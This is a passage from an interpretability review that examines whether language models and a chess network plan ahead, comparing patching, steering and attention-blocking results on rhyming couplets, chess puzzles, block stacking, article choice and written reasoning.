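Taking the same five heads' outputs straight from the donor run had redirected 46% of lines. The rise to 57% is probably not a real improvement. The first lines in a pair differ only in the cue word, so if the first stage replaces the cue word's state at every layer, everything up to the newline is identical to the donor run. In that case, the two versions are the same experiment, and the 11-point difference comes only from the random sampling of lines. Replacing the state at every layer also means that the first stage doesn't isolate a single step, because information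 about the new cue word can reach the heads through the comma. This indirect route can't matter much for the three heads that give the cue word at least 95% of their attention weight.

The MLP result is weak evidence that the newline stores a sound rather than a chosen word. If MLPs at the newline turned the sound of "fear" into a planned word such as "appear", inserting their outputs might have moved some lines towards that word. Instead, the effective signal came from heads that read the cue word. The evidence is weak because the heads at the newline were still supplying the original sound and may have outweighed the MLPs.

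These results concern only the write edges. In the second stage, every head after the newline runs normally, so the rhyme can enter the second line by any route. Ma and Rui did not identify the read edges and leave open whether the model reads the newline in ordinary generation or only responds to a rhyme patched in there.

Their steering experiments suggest where the read edges might be. They computed steering vectors from 100 first lines for each of ten rhyme families. In Gemma-3-27B, adding such a vector at the newline at layers 30 to 40 gave 85% to 95% of lines the new rhyme. A change that enters after layer 40 can reach the second line only through heads in later layers. The model has 62 layers, so some heads in the last third of the network must be able to read a rhyme from the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same steering method worked only at the cue word.

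### Gemma 2 2B ignores a changed newline

Jacopin's newline patches in Gemma 2 2B, which has about a tenth as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B, had almost no effect on the rhyme. When the donor poem's third line ended in a different rhyme, 11 of 1,260 lines ended in the donor's rhyme, compared with 4 without the patch (*p* = 0.12). Replacing one layer at a time produced 10 such lines (*p* = 0.18), and the original rhyme was about as common as before (384 lines against 357). The design could have detected a rate of 1.4%, far below the 67% that Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B.

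The patch did change the newline. The cosine similarity between the donor's and the recipient's newline states was as low as 0.925. For two vectors of equal length, this corresponds to an angle of about 22 degrees, and the difference between them is 39% as long as either one:

√(2 × (1 − 0.925)) = 0.39

So the newline's state depends on the word that ended the third line, but the model hardly uses that information for the rhyme.

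As a further control, Jacopin replaced a newline's state with a copy of itself, and the output stayed the same in all 42 runs. He did not patch the cue word, but the results for Gemma-3 partly make up for this. Patching the cue word redirected 37% of lines in the 1B version and 78% in the 4B version, while patching the newline redirected at most 1% in either.

Jacopin also measured what share of the features active at each position promote words with the upcoming rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the share was zero at the newlines and 0.28% mid-line. He used only one poem per model, and his features may not represent every plan. Still, the result fits the conclusion of Nainani and colleagues that Gemma 2 2B improvises, and it contrasts with Gemma 2 9B, where Maar and colleagues found a feature for the "-ight" rhyme that is active at the newline.

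### A routing head that reads the cue word

Gemma 2 2B rhymed in more than a quarter of the lines, presumably by taking the sound from the cue word. One of its attention heads may help carry that sound. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, describes heads that he thinks carry the model's choice of rhyme to the output. Prolepsis is his term for an early commitment that later layers do not correct.

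In Jacopin's example, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about," and the fourth stops just before its last word. He suppressed features for the "-out" rhyme and added a feature for "around", then measured how this changed the attention from the last position to the altered one in each of the model's 208 heads. Head 5 in layer 21 (L21:H5) changed most, with its attention weight falling from 0.316 to 0.270. The weight for head 6 in layer 20 rose from 0.107 to 0.134. Jacopin concludes that some heads shift attention away from the old rhyme while others pick up the new one.

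The paper calls the altered position the planning site, but in this experiment it is the position of the cue word "about", two tokens before the newline. According to a correction added in July 2026, the planning site in the paper's main experiment was the last token of the prompt, and later tests found no effect on the rhyme at the newline. If L21:H5 carries the rhyme at all, it reads it from the cue word.

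The evidence that it carries the rhyme is weak, because a head's attention weight on the cue word doesn't show whether the head passes on a new rhyme. In his main experiment, Jacopin had also added the same features at each position in turn, at the same strength. When he added them at any position before the last, including the cue word, the probability of "around" stayed at about 5 in 100 million. L21:H5's attention shifted, but the new word did not reach the output.

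The change in L21:H5 also can't be a response to the new word, because the feature for "around" acts on layers 22 to 25, after layer 21 has computed its attention. Almost all of the change came from suppressing the "-out" features. Without the suppression, the weight changed by only 0.0035, and strictly it shouldn't have changed at all.

A further experiment has the same weakness. Jacopin first made "around" likely by intervening at the last position, then added a competing feature in layers 23 to 25. The attention of L21:H5 did not change, which he interprets as a sign that the model had irrevocably committed itself. But layer 21 runs before layers 23 to 25, so the added feature could not have affected its attention. The competing word also failed to become likely, which is better evidence, but it only shows that this one feature was too weak.

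He measured the heads of Gemma 2 2B on a single poem. In Llama 3.2 1B he used several poems, and a different head changed most on each. The total shift in attention was larger in Llama than in Gemma, although Llama rhymes less reliably, so the size of the shift is a poor measure of how well a model carries its rhyme. Copying the output of L21:H5 from the altered run into a normal one would be a more informative test, because it would show whether the rhyme changes. Maar and colleagues ran a test like this on two heads in Gemma 2 9B and recovered most of the effect of steering.

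### Scale, model family or method?

The table compares what happens in different models when researchers change only the newline. The patching results are the share of lines that took on the donor's rhyme.

| Model | Patching the whole state | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | About 1%, not clearly above chance | No new rhyme |
| Gemma2 9B | – | Strong effect |
| Gemma-3 1B to 12B | 0% to 1% | Weak |
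| Gemma-3 27B | 67% | Strong effect |
| Qwen3 up to 32B | 1% to 7% | Weak |
| Llama-3 up to 70B | 0% to 2% | Weak |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | – | 70% of lines end in the added word |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | New ending roughly half of the time |

Size alone can't explain the pattern, because steering works at the newline in a model with 9 billion parameters and fails in one with 70 billion. Depth can't explain it either, since Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, Qwen3-32B has 64 and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. Jacopin suggests, based on two models, that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. Even if true, this would not explain why only some deep models use the newline.

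When Ma and Rui patched the cue word, Gemma-3-12B took on the new rhyme slightly more often than Gemma-3-27B (90% against 85%), yet the newline had no effect in the smaller model. The 27B model therefore doesn't differ from the others simply because it rhymes better. In Qwen3, the effect of the cue word rose from 1% to 76% with model size, while the effect of the newline stayed close to zero. Larger Qwen3 models use the cue word better without moving the rhyme elsewhere, which agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that Qwen3 models retrieve the sound from the end of the first line shortly before producing the rhyme.

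Scale may still matter within the Gemma family, since newline patching fails in Gemma-3-12B and works in the next larger model. Hanna and Ameisen conjecture that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. Returning to the cue word is simple and works well for couplets, so there may be little pressure to learn another method. But comparing two neighbouring sizes can't establish a general threshold, because other differences in how Google trained them could explain the result.

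Tokenization is another possible explanation, since Gemma-3 gives the newline its own token, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge it with the comma. A separate newline token might be an easier place to store information. But the smaller Gemma-3 models use the same tokenizer, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation.

Differences in method explain little of the split among open models. In the largest model of each family, Ma and Rui got the same answer from patching and from steering. This agreement matters because steering vectors are hard to compare across models. Jacopin found that vectors computed in the same way had a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier can steer one model much more strongly than another. Patching needs no multiplier because it inserts a state the model itself produced. In April, Jacopin had reported that patching and steering with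 average differences both failed to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. Both methods work in Gemma-3-27B, so the failure may have had more to do with the model than with the methods, though he counted a success only when the target word became the most likely one.

The comparison with Claude is less certain because Lindsey and colleagues steered individual features for particular words, while the studies of open models mostly tested rhyme families. No whole-state patch of a Claude newline is available. Claude 3.5 Haiku may store more at the newline than the open models do, or its 30 million features may have made a stored word easier to find.

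A model might also spread its plan over the cue word and the newline, so that changing one position isn't enough to redirect the line. Patching the newline alone would then miss the plan, as could any other single-position test. This is unlikely in models such as Gemma-3-12B, where patching the cue word alone redirects 90% of lines. That patch also changes what the newline reads, but patching the newline alone made no difference.

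### How the newline can redirect the rhyme without being necessary

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline's activations with those from a donor prompt redirects most lines to the donor's rhyme, yet the model still rhymed when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the newline. These results are compatible because the model has two sources of information about the rhyme. Replacing the newline's activations makes the two conflict, while blocking attention to the newline leaves the other source available.

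Suppose that the second line gives each rhyme family a score, to which the newline adds 3 points and the cue word adds 2, and that the model needs at least 2 points to rhyme reliably. These invented numbers reproduce the main results:

| Intervention | Original rhyme | Donor's rhyme | Likely ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | Original rhyme |
| Block the newline | 2 | 0 | Original rhyme |
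| Block the cue word | 3 | 0 | Original rhyme |
| Block both | 0 | 0 | No reliable rhyme |
| Give the newline a donor's rhyme | 2 | 3 | Donor's rhyme |
| Change the cue word after the newline has read it | 3 | 2 | Original rhyme |

The same pattern appears whenever the newline contributes more than the cue word and either one is enough on its own. On this account, the model reads both positions in every ordinary couplet. The two heads in Gemma2 9B that attend to both positions would work this way.

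The cue word might instead be only a backup, and the mask itself may strengthen it. The experiment in the last row of the table bears on this, and Ma and Rui came close to it when they patched the cue word in late layers, after the five heads had acted. The cue word then held the donor's rhyme while the newline still held the original, and the share of lines with the donor's rhyme dropped sharply. So in its later layers, the model seems to take little from the cue word as long as it can read the newline. But the second line's tokens may have read the original cue word in earlier layers, which a late patch doesn't affect.

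The model is unlikely to use the newline only when the patch creates a conflict, because a head at a later position adds the newline's value vector in proportion to the weight it gives the newline, whether or not the cue word supports the same rhyme. If the weight is the same in an unpatched run, the head also delivers the newline's original rhyme in that run. The patch could still create a route that doesn't otherwise exist if it raised the weight by changing the newline's key, or if the mismatch activated components that are normally inactive. Comparing the attention weights of the patched and unpatched runs would test the first possibility, but that requires knowing which heads read the newline, and nobody has identified them in Gemma-3-27B.

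## What have these interventions shown outside rhyming?

Researchers have also blocked or patched information between positions in models that play chess, stack blocks, answer questions, continue stories and reason in writing. In some of these tasks the plan stays in the model's internal states, as it does in a couplet, while in others the model writes its plan out as text that later tokens can attend to.

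### Future moves in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters that takes in a board, with each of the 64 squares treated like a token, and gives each legal move a probability. The full engine also uses a separate program to search through future moves, but they left it out, so any plan they found was inside the network.

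In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network outputs just the knight move, which makes sense only because of the rook move. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the first move lands on g6 and the third on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should contain information that affects its choice of the knight move.

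They collected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a much smaller network doesn't. For each puzzle they made a donor board by adding, removing or moving one piece so that the correct move was no longer good. They then patched states from the donor run into the original run, one square and one layer at a time.

Researchers studying a chess-playing network also cut attention edges. Patching the output of head 12 in layer 12 had a larger effect than patching any other head. In this head, the first move's landing square often attends strongly to the third move's, and the researchers set only this weight to zero. In another experiment, they used heads whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves, such as "rook heads". In the heads for the piece that makes the third move, they cut attention to that move's landing square so that the network could not work out what the piece would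 do there.

They measured the effects in log odds, where *p* is the probability of the correct move:

log odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

A fall of 1.5 takes a probability of 50% down to 18%.

| Intervention | Fall in the log odds of the correct move |
|---|---|
| Patch the third move's landing square in layer 10 | 1.88 on average |
| Patch whichever unrelated square matters most in layer 10 | 0.55 on average |
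| Zero the single weight in head 12 of layer 12 | More than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles |
| Cut attention to the third move's landing square in the matching piece heads | At least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |

The single weight is one of about 1.5 million in the network, and zeroing it had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same head together. Cutting attention to a random square in the piece heads, or using the heads for other pieces, had little effect. These controls make general damage to the network an unlikely explanation. The patching result also suggests that, by layer 10, the network's representation of the third move's landing square includes information from elsewhere on the board, because the altered piece was on a different square.

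The single-weight result doesn't hold for every kind of puzzle. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the rest, zeroing the single weight had a smaller effect than zeroing the other 4,095.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Cruz found that how the network looks ahead depends on the type of position. In three-move puzzles where the opponent captures on the first landing square, patching head 12 in layer 12 lowered the log odds by 0.73. When all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. In some longer puzzles, the same head also seems to carry information from the landing square of the fifth move. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two lines of play that were about equally good. Disrupting the third move's landing square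 in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as one would expect if it compares where the two lines lead.

### Why squares differ from tokens

The chess network processes all 64 squares at once, and every square can attend to every other. Its only order of processing is from layer to layer, so "first" and "third" refer to turns in the game. The first move's landing square can read from the third move's. The closest equivalent in a couplet would be an early word reading from a later one, which a language model's mask prevents.

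This makes a block easier to interpret in one respect. The network writes nothing between forming a plan and using it, so text can't carry the plan past the block. But information can still bypass the block through any of the other squares, in either direction.

The network also never has to keep a plan between moves. After the opponent replies, it receives a new board without access to its earlier states, so it has to work out the third move again when it is time to play it. The experiments show that a future move can influence the present one, which resembles backward planning, but they can't show whether a stored plan lasts while a model writes word by word.

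### A solution that the network reads but doesn't play

The chess network sometimes ranks the right move first in an intermediate layer but then outputs a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles where this happens and zeroed the same attention weight as Jenner and colleagues. The log odds of the correct move again fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of them, this weight mattered more than the head's other 4,095 weights together.

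In one example, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The network would not have played the move in either case, but it was still reading information about the continuation. The final layers seem to override the solution in favour of safer play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

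A model could read "rabbit" from the newline and still end its line with another word, because a later layer makes a more common phrase more likely. Blocking attention to the newline would then lower the logit of "rabbit" without changing the line, so a couplet experiment that only counts rhymes would miss that the model had read the stored word.

### Block stacking with written steps

In *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), language models rearrange coloured blocks. The prompt describes the starting arrangement and the goal, and the model fills in the colours in steps such as "pick-up white" and "stack white on-top-of table". The model therefore writes out its plan one step at a time, although it may also hold hidden information about steps it hasn't written yet. Men and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on this task and analysed 400 six-step problems that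 the models solved.

A probe on the states at the first step predicted the colour in the sixth with 0.51 accuracy. The start and the goal determine the best plan in these problems, so the probe may have partly computed the colour from them rather than reading it from a stored plan.

Men and colleagues tested whether earlier steps influence later ones by setting the keys of all colour words in the earlier steps to zero in every layer, then restoring the keys for one step at a time. Restoring step 2 raised the probability of the correct colour in step 6 by 0.24, and restoring step 3 raised the probability of the correct colour in step 5 by 0.46. They conclude that the models look ahead instead of considering only the next action.

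Setting a key to zero doesn't block an attention edge, because the colour word still receives some weight and its value still passes on the colour. If the original score was −2, a zero key raises the score to 0 and its exponential from 0.14 to 1, so the head attends to the word more. The experiment therefore measures the effect of shifting attention, and the models may still have had access to all the colours.

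Even completely blocking attention to the earlier steps would not show look-ahead here. To choose step 5, a model has to know which blocks it has already moved, and the earlier steps record those moves. If step 3 picked up the gray block and the model can't read "gray", it can't tell how the blocks are currently arranged. A model that considers only one action at a time would have the same problem. Men and colleagues found that recent steps usually mattered most, which fits this simpler explanation well.

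### Choosing "a" or "an" before the noun

A model that answers a question with "an elephant" has to write "an" before "elephant". Maar and colleagues used 20 pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", to test whether the noun a model has yet to write influences its choice of article. They computed steering vectors from questions about each noun and added them at one position near the end of a question. The prompt then continued with "Answer:", so attention had to carry the change from the steered position to the colon, where the model predicts the article.

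Steering changed the choice of article in the expected direction in all 23 models. It usually worked best at the last word of the question. Steering at the question mark worked better in only some cases, mainly in Llama and Qwen models on questions that either noun could answer. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it much less often than a question about that other noun did.

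These results show that the article depends on information near the end of the question, but not that the model has stored an answer there. The vector for "elephant" comes from questions about elephants, so it may contain clues such as size or habitat that the model uses to derive the noun again at the colon. The other words in the question would still point to the original answer, which could explain why steering often failed on suggestive questions. Maar and colleagues did not block attention in this task.

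In Gemma2 9B, the two heads that carry the rhyme in couplets contribute little to these answers. Another head, head 13 in layer 39, seems particularly important, but Maar and colleagues report no effect size for it. The model therefore probably doesn't use one general mechanism to read plans.

A second experiment, on Gemma-3-27B, comes closer to separating the planned answer from the words that lead up to it. Its questions concern simple subtraction, such as how many of seven keys remain after someone loses four. The answer begins with "Now there", so the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number. Maar and colleagues steered at the question mark between the answers 1 and 3:

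| Original answer | Steered verb | Steered number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "are" in 52.8% of cases | "3" in 0.0% |
| 3 | "is" in 9.4% of cases | "1" in 9.0% |

For the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. There were only ten test questions for each answer. If this question was one of them, it accounts for nearly all of the 9.4%.

As a control, Maar and colleagues added the word "is" to the prompt instead of steering, and the model never answered "1". Steering at the question mark must therefore have influenced the number by some route other than the visible verb. This is good evidence of a hidden influence, but it comes from very few questions. Hanna and Ameisen ran similar tests on articles and verbs in Qwen3, but they intervened at the same position that predicts the article or verb, so their results don't show whether a later position reads a plan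 stored at an earlier one.

### Predictable animals in stories

Hanna and Ameisen patched an earlier position in an experiment that gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. Dong and colleagues had reported in 2025 that a probe could predict choices like this from the end of the prompt, and had taken this as a sign of planning. Any such plan would be hidden, because the model has not written anything at that point.

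The probes worked fairly well in some models. For the four most common animals, they reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3 8B and about 0.6 in Qwen3 8B. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the state at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model, the new sentence contained that animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and any animal other than the original in fewer than 30%.

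Although the end of the prompt contained information about the animal, changing that information rarely changed which animal the model chose. The patch covered all layers, so it can't have missed the right layer, but it may have missed a plan spread over several positions, as Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge. The model could also still read the story's first sentence, and may have used it to choose a suitable animal. Patching the states of that sentence as well would have shown whether the choice depends on it.

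They also doubt that the task requires a plan. One model introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious. A couplet restricts its last word much more, and the same kind of patch at the newline redirected 67% of lines in Gemma-3-27B.

### Blocking a sentence of written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some sentences in that reasoning are explicit plans. *Thought Anchors* (2025) looks for sentences with an unusually large influence on later reasoning or on the final answer. One of its three methods suppresses attention to a sentence and measures the effect on what follows.

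This intervention can show that later text depends on the sentence, but it can't isolate a hidden plan. Suppose a model writes "I'll count the even cases first". The positions of these tokens represent the words, and they may also contain something the model hasn't written, such as a guess at the answer. Blocking attention to the sentence removes both, so if the later reasoning changes, it may have needed only the words. This ambiguity doesn't arise at the newline of a couplet, because the newline character gives no clue to the rhyme.

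A null result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have repeated its plan in a later sentence or derived it again from the question. *Thought Anchors* acknowledges that a later sentence can have several causes, each sufficient on its own, and that suppressing attention forces the model to process unfamiliar internal states.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) uses a narrower block, stopping only the first token of a reasoning step from attending to the previous step. This weakened the internal representation of the new step's type more than masking a random earlier stretch of text did. The same mask did not consistently weaken representations of text functions unrelated to reasoning, so the effect seems fairly specific to reasoning. But the measure is a representation inside the model, not the text it goes on to write, and the masked step is again written out.

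*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) only measures attention. It scores sentences by how much attention they receive from sentences several steps later, and finds that many high-scoring ones express plans or reflect on the reasoning so far. Attention alone doesn't show what the later text used from these sentences. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li, Dong and colleagues replaced tokens that receive a lot of attention with other likely ones. This changed the later reasoning more than replacing other tokens did. Because they changed the visible text, the result is evidence about the written words, not about a hidden state behind them.

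*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) replaces all of the written reasoning with padding of the same length, then runs the model again to see whether its decision changes. It rejects attention masking as unworkable because the end of the reasoning is unknown until the model finishes generating it. However, the text is already complete in the second run, so a mask would be possible there. Either method would remove the words along with any hidden information.

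A researcher could test whether a planning sentence's states carry more than its words by keeping the sentence and replacing only its states. Suppose a model writes the same planning sentence in its solutions to two different problems. The researcher gives the later tokens of one solution the keys and values that the sentence had in the other. The words are identical, so any change in the later text must come from something else in the states. This could still be general information about the problem rather than a plan, so the two problems should be as similar as possible.

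*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies filler tokens, which come before the answer and can improve it even though they express no reasoning. Anything they contribute about the problem must therefore be hidden from the text. The study tested Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on four-digit multiplication after ten worked examples. One condition blocked the last stretch of filler from reading the examples, and another blocked it from reading anything before that stretch. Accuracy changed by at most 1% to 2%, and the filler still helped.

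If the second mask also covered the question, the model could not have done any of the multiplication in that stretch of filler, so the benefit must have had another source. The study concludes that the benefit is spread over the sequence and doesn't depend on one dominant attention route. In a counting task without examples, by contrast, stopping the filler tokens from attending to one another hurt performance more than stopping them from attending to the question.
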